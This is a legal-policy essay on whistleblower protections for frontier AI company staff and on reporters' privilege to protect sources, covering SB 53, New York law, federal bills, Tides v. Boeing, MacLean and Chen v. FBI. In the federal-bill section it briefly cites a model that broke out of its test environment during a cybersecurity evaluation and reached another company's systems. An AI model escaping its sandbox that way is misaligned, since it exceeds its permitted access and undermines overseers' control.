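SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, added rules from January 2026 for developers of frontier models, which it defines by the very large amount of computing power used to train them. A covered employee may report a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk, even if nobody has broken a law. The employee may also report a breach of SB 53. Either report may go to the state Attorney General, a federal authority, a superior, or another covered employee with authority to investigate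 or correct the problem.

SB 53 covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Someone on the safety team would probably qualify, but an engineer who came across the evaluation while working on the product might not. The danger must also meet a high threshold, which Ganz and Koch give as a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage. They criticise the law for also specifying how the harm must come about. A model that gave dangerous medical advice to individual users would be unlikely to meet that definition, however many of them it harmed.

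The right to report breaches of SB 53 may turn out to be more useful. The law requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and to follow it. Before SB 53, a company that departed from its framework would only have broken a promise. If the company's framework said it would not launch a model that failed a particular test, and the evaluation showed that this one had failed, the launch might have broken the law. The engineer could report it under section 1102.5 even if they were not on the safety team.

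SB 53 also requires large developers to run an anonymous internal reporting process, and all frontier developers must tell covered employees about their rights. This resembles what the Right to Warn signatories wanted, but the company can still run the process itself, and the signatories' request to be able to go public if the process failed did not become law.

### New York's broader protection

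Section 740 of New York's Labor Law covers current and former employees and some independent contractors who report a violation of law, or a practice that they reasonably believe poses a "substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". The danger does not have to involve 50 potential casualties, and the law covers people whose jobs have nothing to do with risk.

If the engineer worked in the company's New York office, the evaluation could therefore support a protected disclosure even if the launch was legal. The engineer would need to reasonably believe that the danger was substantial and specific, so a general worry about AI would not be enough. The engineer would have to make a good-faith effort to tell a supervisor before going to a public body, unless an exception applied. Exceptions include an imminent and serious danger or a reasonable fear that the supervisor would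 destroy evidence.

The statute defines "public body" broadly to include legislators, courts, regulators, prosecutors and the police, but not the press. It would therefore protect the engineer for sending the evaluation to a member of Congress, but not for sending it to the New York Times.

The RAISE Act, New York's law on frontier models, takes effect in January 2027. It contains no whistleblower section, so employees will have to rely on section 740. The Act should still help them because it creates new safety and transparency duties, and section 740 will let them report breaches of those duties as violations of law.

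| Law or proposal | Who is covered | What they may report | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| California Labor Code 1102.5 | Employees | Violations of law | Government agencies; superiors; colleagues who can investigate or correct the problem |
| California SB 53 | Frontier developers' employees who handle the risk of critical safety incidents | Specific and substantial dangers from catastrophic risks; breaches of SB 53 | State Attorney General; federal authorities; superiors; covered colleagues who can investigate or correct the problem |
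| New York Labor Law 740 | Current and former employees; some contractors | Violations of law; substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety | Supervisors; public bodies, including legislators |
| New York RAISE Act | No whistleblower section | Its breaches are reportable under section 740 | As under section 740 |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (bill) | Current and former employees and contractors | Violations of federal law; failures to respond appropriately to substantial and specific dangers; security lapses | Regulators; law enforcement; Congress; superiors; colleagues who can act |
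| Great American AI Act (draft) | Employees and contractors | Violations of federal law related to AI | Regulators; law enforcement; Congress |

An engineer who wants to go to the press could also report to an official. If the engineer reported a suspected violation to California's Attorney General and then sent a confidential file about it to a newspaper, the company could not lawfully fire the engineer for the report to the Attorney General. California presumes retaliation when an employer punishes an employee within 90 days of a protected report. But the company could rebut the presumption by pointing to the leak, and it would win if it proved by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired anyone who leaked a confidential file.

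### The federal bill

No federal whistleblower law is written for AI company staff. Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues from both parties introduced a bill to create one in May 2025. The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* would cover current and former employees and independent contractors, whatever their role.

Under the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, workers could report a violation of federal law connected with AI, "any failure to appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security, or a security lapse that might let somebody steal advanced AI technology. A worker who was mistaken would still be protected if the belief was reasonable. Princeton CITP's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* explains that the worker would not need to prove that anybody had broken the law.

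The danger category is the bill's most important addition. Sayidali and colleagues give the example of an OpenAI model that broke out of its test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. If an employee had foreseen this and warned the government, it is unclear whether current law would have protected them, because most federal protections for private workers apply only to reports of specific kinds of wrongdoing.

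The phrase about an appropriate response could undo much of that benefit. In *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) urge Congress to delete it. They argue that a worker would have to show both that the danger existed and that the company's response was inadequate, while the company could defend itself by pointing to any response, even a cosmetic one. In the engineer's case, the safety team objected and managers launched anyway, presumably after discussing the objection. The company would call that discussion an appropriate response.

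The bill protects a worker's reports to the appropriate regulatory official or the Attorney General, a regulatory or law enforcement agency, and any member or committee of Congress. Within the company, it protects reports to a supervisor or to someone the worker reasonably believes can deal with the problem. It does not list the press, which fits the sponsors' purpose. When they announced the bill, they complained that AI companies' severance and non-disclosure agreements discouraged disclosures "to the federal government, including Congress" (Office of Senator Chris Coons, *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, 2025).

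A worker who suffered retaliation would first complain to the Labor Department. If the department did not make a final decision within 180 days, the worker could sue in federal court and have a jury trial. A worker who won would get the job back, twice the lost pay with interest, and compensation, including legal costs. The worker would have to show only that the report contributed to the retaliation. No contract could waive these rights or force the worker into private arbitration first.

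Gitau and colleagues find several gaps in the bill's protection even for reports to officials. The bill covers breaches of federal law but not state law, so a worker who reported a company's violation of SB 53 might have no federal protection unless the facts also showed a danger. It leaves out many outside evaluators, who often test a model under an agreement between their organisation and the developer. It does not address immigration status, although a worker on a visa who is dismissed can lose the right to stay in the country. It also does not specify whether back pay includes unvested equity, a serious omission because self-reported figures suggest equity makes up 44% to 57% of the pay of Anthropic's engineers.

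They would also let courts temporarily reinstate a worker while a case continues, and would forbid agreements that discourage reporting. The proposed ban borrows from the SEC's rule against gag clauses.

### Where the federal proposals stand

The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* was introduced in the U.S. Senate on 15 May 2025 and referred the same day to the Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions. A year later, the legislation tracker BillTrack50 still listed that referral as the last action. A House version also exists.

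In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the defence bill. Sayidali and colleagues called the amendment the proposal's best chance of a vote because Congress passes a defence bill every year. They also said it extended protection to contractors, but the original bill already covers them.

The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released on 4 June 2026, has a whistleblower section with similar remedies. The draft falls short of leading state anti-retaliation laws in some respects, although *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), from Trahan's office, says it would raise them to nationwide standards. According to Fisher Phillips' *Congress Proposes First Comprehensive Federal AI Framework*, a worker could report a violation of federal law related to AI to a regulatory official,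 the Attorney General, a law enforcement agency or Congress. The law firm's account mentions no protection for reporting a danger that broke no law. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* says that California's SB 53 and Illinois's SB 315 go further than the draft because they also require companies to tell staff about their rights and provide an anonymous internal channel.

The draft could also remove protection that workers already have. For three years, it would block state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* says that laws of general applicability would survive, which should include section 1102.5 and section 740. SB 53 is at much greater risk because it was written for developers of frontier models. If courts held that the ban reached its whistleblower section, a safety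 researcher in California would lose the right to report a catastrophic danger that involved no violation of law.

In July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, a narrower bill that *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes as drawn from the earlier draft. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, 2026) lists no whistleblower section. The bill would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers in transparency, auditing and incident reporting. Retaliation is not on that list, so SB 53's employee protections would have a better chance of surviving than under the draft. But the bill targets the safety rules in SB 53 and the RAISE Act, and without those rules employees would have fewer violations to report.

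None of this looks close to becoming law. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records no action on the FRONTIER Act after its referral to House committees on 23 July. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported on 17 September that none of the eleven had reached the House floor.

### The Boeing auditors

In Tides v. Boeing, two Boeing employees argued that one of these lists of recipients should be read broadly enough to cover disclosures to the press, because officials read newspapers. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, decided the case in 2011.

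Nicholas Tides and Matthew Neumann were auditors in Boeing's Seattle area offices who worked on the company's compliance with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after the Enron accounting scandal. They believed that Boeing's controls over its computer systems were inadequate and that managers were pressing auditors to give favourable results. They raised concerns internally, and then both spoke to a reporter at the Seattle Post-Intelligencer, which published a story in July 2007 about weaknesses in Boeing's computer security. Boeing, which barred staff from giving company information to the media without approval, investigated and fired both men.

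The auditors sued under the whistleblower section of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. It protects employees of public companies who give information about suspected fraud to a federal regulatory or law enforcement agency, to Congress, or to a supervisor. It also protects an employee who causes information "to be provided" to one of those recipients, and the auditors argued that a newspaper story could do that.

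The court ruled for Boeing because Congress had named three kinds of recipient and the media was not one of them. If the law protected telling a reporter because an official might read the article, it would protect telling anybody, and the list would serve no purpose. The court pointed out that Congress had written a broader law for federal employees, which protects "any disclosure" of the relevant kinds of wrongdoing.

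The AI Whistleblower Protection Act copies the structure of the Sarbanes-Oxley list. It protects workers for "providing information" to the named recipients but lacks the phrase about causing information to be provided, so a leaker would have an even weaker argument than the auditors had in Tides. Section 1102.5 and SB 53 also name their recipients. Tides does not bind California's state courts when they interpret those laws, but they could easily apply the same reasoning.

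The auditors' internal complaints might have qualified for protection by themselves, but Boeing fired them for talking to the newspaper. An engineer who has made a protected report can likewise still be fired for talking to a journalist.

### When private employees can talk to the press

Other laws do protect some private-sector employees who speak to journalists. The broadest is the National Labor Relations Act of 1935, which gives most private-sector employees the right to act together for "mutual aid or protection", whether or not they have a union. That right can include seeking public support through the press.

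Karen-Jo Young, who worked at a hospital in Maine, wrote to a local newspaper in 2017 to criticise staffing shortages and support the hospital's nurses in their dispute with management. The hospital fired her for breaking its policy on contact with the media. The National Labor Relations Board, which enforces the National Labor Relations Act, ruled the firing illegal, and a federal appeals court agreed in 2021.

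The right covers only activity connected to working conditions. In Waters of Orchard Park, a 2004 case about a New York nursing home, the board ruled against nurses who had called a state hotline about excessive heat in the building, because they had acted out of concern for the residents and the quality of care was not one of their own terms of employment. If the Act did not protect a call to a regulator about other people's safety, an engineer who told a newspaper that a model was unsafe for the public would have a weak claim.

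The engineer would be better protected when talking about the job. A group of safety researchers could tell a reporter that the company had cut their team, forced them to finish evaluations overnight or threatened people who objected. Those are working conditions, even though the public would care about them for other reasons. The researchers could lose protection by handing over confidential technical documents or by attacking the product in a way the board or a court considered disloyal. The Act also excludes supervisors and gives little protection to an employee who acts alone, with no connection to a shared concern.

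California law fills part of that last gap. Labor Code section 232.5 forbids employers from punishing an employee, even one who acts alone, for disclosing information about working conditions. The section does not limit whom the employee may tell, but it is not meant to permit disclosure of proprietary information or trade secrets. It would probably protect the engineer for describing the pressure on the safety team, but not for handing over the evaluation.

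Some safety laws protect a wider range of disclosures, including some to the press. The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 protects workers who make complaints "under or related to" it. In Donovan v. R.D. Andersen Construction Company (1982), a federal court in Kansas held that this could cover a worker who had taken concerns about workplace safety to a newspaper. The Labor Department has also treated contact with the media as protected under several environmental and nuclear safety statutes. These laws describe protected activity broadly instead of limiting it to complaints made to listed recipients, so workers who go to the press can make the argument that failed for the Boeing auditors.

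The precedents help AI company staff only a little, because the 1970 Act concerns hazards to workers and the others concern particular industries. They are more useful as models for a new law. Congress could protect workers who talk to the press without mentioning the press in the statute, by borrowing the wording of a nuclear safety statute instead of the Sarbanes-Oxley list.

Connecticut offers the most direct protection. The First Amendment restrains governments and normally gives employees no rights against a private company, but section 31-51q of Connecticut's statutes makes private employers liable for disciplining or firing someone for exercising free speech rights under the federal or state constitution. The speech must concern a matter of public interest and must not substantially interfere with the employee's job performance or working relationship with the employer.

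Connecticut's Supreme Court applied the law to private workplaces in Cotto v. United Technologies (1999). In Trusz v. UBS Realty Investors (2015), it held that the state constitution can protect even what employees say as part of their jobs, if they speak about serious wrongdoing or threats to health and safety. The second ruling would matter a great deal to employees whose job is to evaluate AI systems, who often have the best information about them.

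An engineer in Connecticut could argue that telling a newspaper about a dangerous launch was protected speech. The company would answer that leaking a confidential file destroys any working relationship, and a court might well agree. The engineer would have a better chance if they had described the danger without sharing the file. But most staff of the leading AI companies work in other states, and California has no general equivalent of Connecticut's protection.

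### The air marshal who told MSNBC

Federal employees have much stronger protection, as the Supreme Court confirmed in Department of Homeland Security v. MacLean (2015). Robert MacLean was a federal air marshal, an armed officer who travels on passenger flights. In July 2003 the Transportation Security Administration warned marshals about a possible hijacking plot, but within days it cancelled overnight missions from Las Vegas, where MacLean worked, to save money on hotels.

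MacLean thought the decision was dangerous and illegal. He complained to a supervisor and to the department's inspector general, but neither acted. He then told an MSNBC reporter. After the story appeared, members of Congress criticised the agency, and it reversed the decision within 24 hours. It later learned that MacLean was the source, and fired him in 2006 for revealing sensitive security information.

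The statute for federal employees protects "any disclosure" that the employee reasonably believes shows a violation of law or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, among other things. It makes exceptions for disclosures "specifically prohibited by law" and for information that an executive order requires to be kept secret. The agency's regulations banned MacLean's disclosure. The Court ruled seven to two that a regulation was not a "law" in this sense and that no statute specifically prohibited the disclosure. He was protected even though he had gone to a journalist.

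The government had warned that the ruling would let individual employees endanger the public by revealing security information. Chief Justice John Roberts took that concern seriously, but wrote that it was for Congress or the President to address. In dissent, Justice Sonia Sotomayor argued that Congress had in effect prohibited the disclosure by ordering the agency to make the regulations.

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act uses this statute's standard of a substantial and specific danger but omits the phrase "any disclosure". An engineer at a federal agency who discovered that it had deployed a dangerous AI system could therefore be protected for telling a reporter, but an engineer who found the same danger at the company that built the system would not be, even if Congress passed the bill.

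Even the federal protection is under some pressure. In *Bill would let federal whistleblowers sue if disciplined over violating NDAs*, Wagner (2026) reported in September that the Trump administration was considering greatly expanding the use of non-disclosure agreements at federal agencies, and that Virginia Democrats had responded with a bill to strengthen employees' rights.

### Europe's conditions for going public

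Under certain conditions, the European Union protects private-sector employees who go public. The EU adopted its Whistleblower Directive in 2019, and member states carry it out through national laws. One of the two main routes to protection in Article 15 covers people who have already reported to the authorities, with or without reporting internally first, and have seen no appropriate action within the deadline, usually three months.

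The other is for people with good reason to skip those steps. They must have reasonable grounds to believe that the breach may pose an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, such as a risk of irreversible damage. Alternatively, they must have reasonable grounds to believe that reporting to the authorities would risk retaliation or be unlikely to succeed, for instance because someone might destroy evidence or an authority might be colluding with the wrongdoer.

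The directive has applied to breaches of the EU's AI Act since August 2026. An engineer in a company's Paris office could in principle tell a newspaper about such a breach without losing protection. The directive also shields people from liability for revealing information, including trade secrets, if they meet its conditions and have reasonable grounds to think the disclosure is necessary to expose the breach. Someone who sends a reporter an entire evaluation when two pages would have exposed the breach might fail that test.

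The directive is weak on AI safety because it covers only breaches of law. It would not cover a launch that frightened the safety team but complied with the AI Act and other EU rules. That gap is smaller than it would be in the United States, because the AI Act requires companies with the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. A company that ignored a serious evaluation might be breaking that rule.

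British law has also protected some disclosures to the press since 1998, under certain conditions. An employee's protection at a multinational AI company can therefore depend on which office they work in, even when the concern is about the same model.

### Whether American law should follow

Two policy papers from July 2026, both from AIWI and the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment (CARMA), a think tank, disagree on whether to recommend protecting whistleblowers who go public. Ganz and Koch note that international best practice protects public disclosures about urgent or grave danger, or about wrongdoing that persistently goes unaddressed. They write that this is "unprecedented in the US, so we would not recommend it". Gitau and colleagues, who include both Ganz and Koch, also call it unprecedented but recommend it.

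Their proposed amendment closely resembles Article 15. It would protect a worker who had already reported internally or externally without getting adequate action in a reasonable time. It would also protect one who reasonably believed there was an imminent and serious danger to public safety or health, or that reporting would be futile or lead to retaliation or concealment of evidence. Classified information would stay excluded.

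"Unprecedented" is too strong as a description of American law. MacLean told a television network's website about a security decision and kept his protection. The Maine hospital employee wrote to a newspaper, and the Labor Department has protected workers who took safety complaints to the media. It is easier to defend the narrower claim that none of the statutes and drafts aimed at AI company staff protects disclosures to the press, and that expressly adding such protection to a general law for private employees would be a real change. That may be a reason for campaigners to expect opposition, but it has little bearing on whether the change would be wise.

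The best argument for going to the press is that official channels can fail when they matter most. MacLean tried two of them without success, while a news story changed the policy in a day. Under the federal AI bill, the Labor Department could take 180 days just to consider a complaint about retaliation. Gitau and colleagues report that, under the law the Boeing auditors used, the department's narrow readings led to the dismissal of more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases, many because the worker was employed by a private subsidiary of a public company.

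An agency might also be unwilling to act. A government that buys a company's models, or wants the company to stay ahead of foreign competitors, has reasons to ignore an inconvenient warning. Ganz and Koch themselves stress that agencies need technical expertise to assess disclosures about AI, and that protecting whistleblowers is no more important than having an agency with the power to act.

That power is often missing when the harm is not yet illegal. If the launch broke no law, the Attorney General may have nothing to enforce, and the most a member of Congress can do quickly is ask questions in public. Publicity may then be the only way to change the company's behaviour. Gitau and colleagues suggest that public disclosure could even be an alternative to heavier regulation, because companies could innovate freely as long as insiders could alert the public to risks. The argument would be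 weaker if Congress passed the FRONTIER Act, because workers could then go to the Secretary of Commerce, who would have the power to suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

Opponents can reply that a report to a regulator can stay secret, while a newspaper story can't be withdrawn. This difference matters most when a leaked evaluation includes dangerous technical detail. MacLean's statute excludes classified information, which covers the most dangerous government secrets. Private AI companies have no equivalent system, apart from any classified work, so the same exclusion would miss most hazardous technical detail. The worker would have to identify that detail alone, perhaps while angry or frightened.

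An employee who discloses a trade secret to a regulator may not harm the company, but publication also reveals the secret to competitors and permanently destroys it. The company could respond by letting fewer employees see safety evaluations, which would leave fewer people able to notice a problem.

Journalists also have no duty of care to the company or the public comparable to a regulator's legal duties. The law can require an agency to store a file securely, keep the source's identity confidential and investigate within a deadline. A reporter may do all of this but can't be compelled to, and a newsletter writer may not have the skill or money to protect a sensitive file. A law that protected disclosures to "the press" would also raise again the problem of deciding who counts as the press. The amendment avoids this problem by protecting disclosures to the public generally, but that increases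 the concern about careless recipients.

These objections seem stronger against leaking documents than against speaking to reporters at all. Congress could protect a worker who revealed that a danger existed and that managers had ignored it, without protecting the disclosure of technical details the public did not need. The necessity test in the EU directive does something similar. It would cover most of what the newspaper wanted from the engineer, since the news is that the launch went ahead over the safety team's objection.

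Conditions like these would still require the engineer to judge whether the danger was imminent, whether the company's response was adequate and which pages it was necessary to disclose, and a court might disagree years later. The engineer would therefore still want the reporter not to name them.

The first condition in the proposed amendment is also hard for an anonymous source to meet. The safety team objected to the launch, but the engineer may not have reported anything personally. To be sure of meeting it, the engineer would need to raise the concern with a manager or an agency and keep proof. If the engineer told a manager, the company would have an obvious suspect when the story appeared.

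## When the case is in federal court

None of the whistleblower laws written for AI company staff protects a leak to the press, so the engineer still depends on the reporter's right to stay silent. If the company sued in a California state court, the reporter could rely on the shield law and the ruling against Apple. The company might be able to avoid both by suing in federal court and adding a claim under a federal statute.

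### How a federal court chooses a privilege law

Federal courts use Rule 501 of the Federal Rules of Evidence to decide whether state or federal privilege law determines what a witness may keep secret. The default is federal common law, unless the Constitution, a federal statute or a Supreme Court rule provides otherwise. But in a civil case, state privilege law applies to any claim or defence "for which state law supplies the rule of decision", which roughly means any claim or defence decided under state law.

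The U.S. Government Publishing Office's *Article V. Privileges* (2023) reprints the committee reports that show how Congress arrived at this rule. The Supreme Court had proposed nine specific privileges, including one for trade secrets and one for the identity of government informers, but none for reporters. Congress dropped the list and left the subject to the courts. The House committee added the exception for state claims, which requires federal courts to apply the state's privilege, partly to stop litigants from forum shopping by choosing federal court to avoid that privilege.

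A journalist in federal court may be able to use a state shield law if the case is a dispute under state law between citizens of different states, which a federal court can hear if enough money is at stake. If the case is in federal court because it rests on federal law (a federal-question case), the journalist probably can't, according to the Congressional Research Service.

Many lawsuits combine federal and state claims, and the rule's wording suggests that a judge should apply a different privilege law to each. The Senate committee recognized that the same testimony might be relevant to both claims but privileged for only one. It wanted federal privilege law to cover the whole case, and it thought the judge should admit the evidence in any remaining conflict. Congress enacted the House's wording, but most courts have followed the Senate committee's approach to mixed cases. This makes practical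 sense because a reporter can't name a source for one claim and keep the name secret for the other.

The Ninth Circuit, which covers California, adopted this approach after a death in an Arizona jail. Charles Agster's breathing slowed after staff put him in a restraint chair in August 2001, and he died three days later. His parents sued in state court, the county moved the case to federal court, and the parents asked for its confidential review of the death. Arizona law protects such medical reviews. In *Agster v. Maricopa County* (2005), Judge Noonan held that federal privilege law applied because the suit included both federal and state claims, and that federal law contained no such protection.

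Noonan also declined to create one, although the county argued that most states already had one. He declined partly because Congress had twice considered the subject without providing a privilege. Opponents of a federal common-law privilege for reporters can make the same argument, because Congress has considered shield bills since the 1970s and passed none.

The Ninth Circuit considered the question again in a dispute over whether the same county had agreed to a $975,000 settlement. Presnell on Privileges' *Federal Privilege Law Governs Mediation Evidence for Federal & State Claims* (2014) explains that the court applied federal privilege law because the evidence related to both federal and state claims. A reporter might still argue for state law if the evidence mattered only to a state claim. That argument would not help our engineer, whose name would matter to every claim the company brought.

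### How a trade secret claim changes the privilege

The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 lets a company sue in federal court over the theft of a trade secret connected to interstate or foreign commerce, as an AI company's trade secrets almost always are. Apple did not have this option in 2004. An AI company could now sue an unnamed leaker under the Act and add a California claim for breach of the confidentiality agreement. If the court followed *Agster*, federal privilege law would cover both claims, and the reporter could not rely on California's immunity from contempt or New York's absolute protection.

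This is an inference from the general rule, because *Agster* did not involve trade secrets. But the rule depends only on whether a suit includes a federal claim, so a trade secret claim would probably not be an exception.

The federal claim may also be the company's only way into federal court. The engineer and the company are both in California, so a suit based only on state law would normally have to stay in state court.

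| The company's claims | Where it can sue | Privilege law |
|---|---|---|
| State claims only, with the company and source in the same state | State court | State |
| State claims only, with the company and source in different states | State or federal court | State |
| A federal trade secret claim, alone or with state claims | Federal court | Federal |

The House committee thought its wording would remove the incentive to shop for a court, but it does so only when the plaintiff has no federal claim. Since 2016, a company that wants a reporter to reveal a source's name has had a good reason to plead a federal claim.

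But the company needs a federal claim that survives. In a 2022 California case described by the law firm McGuireWoods, a judge dismissed the federal racketeering claim. The case continued only because the parties came from different states, so the judge applied California privilege law from then on. If a judge dismissed the trade secret claim against the engineer, the reporter could likewise argue that the state shield law applied again, or the case might have to move to state court.

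The newspaper, though, is only a witness and can't ask the judge to dismiss the claim. The engineer could do so anonymously through a lawyer, but would first have to learn about the lawsuit and pay for the lawyer. And if the reporter had to answer before the judge ruled on the claim, regaining the state shield would come too late to help.

Reporters also have to promise confidentiality long before anyone sues. Dorf on Law's *A Very Tentative Proposal to Amend Federal Rule of Evidence 501* (2013) points out that a reporter often can't predict whether a dispute will end up in state or federal court, so the weaker federal protection undermines state protection even for stories that never lead to a federal case. The same problem affects spouses, clergy and lawyers whose states protect their confidential communications more strongly than federal law does. The post acknowledges this and concludes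 that the problem is Rule 501 itself.

### What the reporter would have left

Without the state shield, the reporter could still claim a qualified First Amendment privilege, which federal courts in both California and New York recognise in civil cases. New York's version would probably matter more here, even if the company sued in California, because the court where the witness lives or works normally enforces a federal subpoena. A judge in New York could transfer the dispute to California only if the reporter agreed or the circumstances were exceptional.

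The Second Circuit, which covers New York, set out its test in In re Petroleum Products Antitrust Litigation (1982). A party seeking a confidential source's name must make a clear and specific showing that the name is highly material and relevant, necessary or critical to the claim, and not obtainable from other available sources.

The Ninth Circuit's leading case is Shoen v. Shoen (1993). The court ruled that the plaintiffs had not exhausted other sources for the information they sought, and it did not say whether that information was relevant or crucial to their claims. Like the California court that ruled against Apple, it did not have to decide what happens once a plaintiff has exhausted those sources.

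An AI company that knew only a few people had read the evaluation could soon reach that point, and the leaker's name would be as central to its suit as it was to Apple's. The engineer's anonymity might then depend on whether a federal judge could still protect the source on the ground that the story was important to the public. The D.C. Circuit has held that a judge cannot, in a case that has now reached the Supreme Court.

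### Yanping Chen and Catherine Herridge

Yanping Chen moved from China to the United States in 1987 to study and became a citizen in 2001. She founded the University of Management and Technology in Virginia, which took part in a Defense Department programme that helped pay military students' tuition. In 2010 the FBI began investigating statements she had made on immigration forms about her earlier work in China. Agents searched her home and the university's main office in 2012. Prosecutors decided in 2016 not to charge her.

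In 2017 Fox News ran a series of reports by Catherine Herridge about Chen's alleged ties to the Chinese military and whether the university was helping the Chinese government get information about American service members. Fox published an FBI record of an interview with Chen's daughter, photographs agents had taken from Chen's home, and details from her immigration papers. The Defense Department removed the university from the tuition programme the next year, and its enrolment and revenue fell sharply. Chen also said she received hate mail and death threats (Whitehurst and Tucker, 2026, *Supreme Court declines to halt $800-a-day fine for ex-Fox News reporter*).

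Chen sued the FBI and other agencies in December 2018 under the Privacy Act, which forbids federal agencies to disclose certain records about people without their consent. She did not sue Herridge or Fox. To win damages, she had to prove that the government had acted intentionally or wilfully, which is difficult without knowing who leaked the records. Columbia Journalism Review's *Private Matters* quotes Gabe Rottman of the Reporters Committee, who says this requirement is why Privacy Act plaintiffs pursue journalists. The requirement also led to the order against Toni Locy of USA Today.

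Chen tried other ways of finding the leaker. She questioned 18 current and former government employees under oath, issued 13 subpoenas to outsiders, and obtained sworn statements from 22 officials connected with the investigation. None of this identified the leaker, and in 2022 she subpoenaed Herridge and Fox.

Judge Christopher Cooper of the federal district court in Washington ordered Herridge to answer questions about her source. She refused at a deposition in September 2023 because the court's rules required her to disobey the order before she could appeal it. In February 2024 Cooper held her in contempt and fined her $800 a day, but suspended the fine while she appealed.

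### The D.C. Circuit's two-part test

Three judges of the D.C. Circuit unanimously upheld the order on 30 September 2025. In *Yanping Chen v. FBI*, Judge Katsas (2025) relied on two earlier decisions. In *Zerilli v. Smith* (1981), the court had recognised a qualified privilege in civil cases and ruled for the reporter because the plaintiffs had not tried hard enough to get the information elsewhere. In *Lee v. Department of Justice* (2005), also a Privacy Act case, the court upheld contempt orders against journalists. It held that a plaintiff could overcome the privilege by showing that they had tried hard enough to get the information elsewhere (exhaustion) and that the source's identity was crucial to their case (centrality).

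Herridge accepted that Chen had shown both. She argued that the judge should also weigh the public's interest in national security reporting against Chen's interest in what might be only $1,000, the minimum award under the Privacy Act. Katsas answered that *Lee* did not allow this. Judges who wanted such a test had been in the minority when the full court refused to rehear *Lee*, and a later panel had to follow the majority.

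Katsas did allow a judge to ask one question about the merits, which is whether the claim is frivolous, because a source's name can't be central to a claim that would fail whoever the source was. He decided that Chen's claim was not frivolous. Even if most of Herridge's material was already public, the photographs from Chen's home must have come from someone. A company's claim would have to pass the same test. A reporter could argue that the claim was frivolous because an evaluation was plainly not a trade secret, but that would be difficult to show before anyone had examined the evidence.

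Herridge also asked the court to create a broader privilege under Rule 501, arguing that nearly every state had some form of one. Katsas replied that her own chart of state laws showed how much they differed, including on whether judges should balance interests case by case. Tatel had relied on the same broad agreement among the states in the Plame case, so judges can draw different conclusions from the state laws. Katsas saw little reason for judges to create a common-law exemption that the First Amendment did not require.

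### The arguments for Chen and for Herridge

In Chen's case, an official may have broken the law to hurt her. Congress gave private citizens a right to sue over this kind of leak, but she can't fully exercise it if the only person who can identify the leaker refuses to. Her lawyers told Lucas (2026, *SCOTUS Faces Key First Amendment Case*) that officials should not escape the consequences just because they "launder their unlawful conduct through a reporter". As White warned in Branzburg, an absolute privilege would protect such a leaker as fully as a well-meaning one.

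Her lawyers also defend the two-part test as practical. In *Opposition to Application for a Stay of the Mandate*, Ramkumar, Phillips and Thomson (2026) argue that judges should not rate the newsworthiness of stories or decide which plaintiffs deserve the law's protection. They quote Cooper's finding that, almost two decades after *Lee*, there was little evidence that confidential sources had stopped coming forward. Like the survey White relied on in *Branzburg*, that finding does not account for sources who never contacted a reporter. But Cooper also found that orders to name a source had remained rare, which would limit the damage.

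Herridge's lawyers reply that the test makes the public value of a story irrelevant. If a plaintiff has a Privacy Act claim, needs the name and can't get it elsewhere, "First Amendment privilege always loses," her lawyer Patrick Philbin told the appeals court, as Courthouse News reported. That overstates it a little, since the reporter won in *Zerilli*. But a plaintiff who fails the exhaustion test can usually go back and try other sources, and with enough money will eventually pass.

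In *Journalists Could Be Forced to Out Their Sources*, Stern (2026) makes the broader case for Herridge on behalf of the Freedom of the Press Foundation. He accepts that Chen may genuinely believe the source wronged her, but argues that no individual's financial recovery justifies weakening the confidentiality that investigative reporting depends on. The foundation has also asked Cooper to unseal documents that may have influenced the contempt ruling. According to its *Release sealed documents in Herridge reporter's privilege case*, the FBI's investigation is over and the documents are not classified. While they remain sealed, outsiders can't fully judge whether Chen's need was as strong as Cooper thought.

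Both sides have a serious claim. The Yale Journal on Regulation has discussed reducing the conflict by easing the burdens on Privacy Act plaintiffs. If Chen could prove wilfulness without naming the leaker, she would have less reason to question Herridge. This wouldn't work for an AI company, which wants the name so it can sue the leaker.

The engineer's case differs from the leak about Chen in two ways. The evaluation is about a company's product rather than a private person's family photographs, and the company's losses are commercial. These differences would matter if judges could weigh the public interest, but they are irrelevant under the two-part test.

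### The petition to the Supreme Court

The full D.C. Circuit refused to rehear the case in May 2026, and none of its judges asked for a vote. On 26 June Chief Justice Roberts briefly put the contempt order on hold. On 2 July the Supreme Court declined to extend the hold, although Justice Brett Kavanaugh would have extended it. Chen then asked Cooper to enforce the fine, raise it if Herridge still refused, and bar anyone from helping her pay, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Chen v. FBI* (2024).

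Cooper suspended the fine again on 7 August while Herridge petitioned the Supreme Court to hear her case. He also returned the $14,400 she had already paid, Stern reports. On 2 December Judith Miller, who went to jail over the Plame leak, wrote in *Catherine Herridge and What's at Stake for Investigative Journalism*, in City Journal, that the justices were expected to decide that week whether to take the case. No decision had been reported by 5 December.

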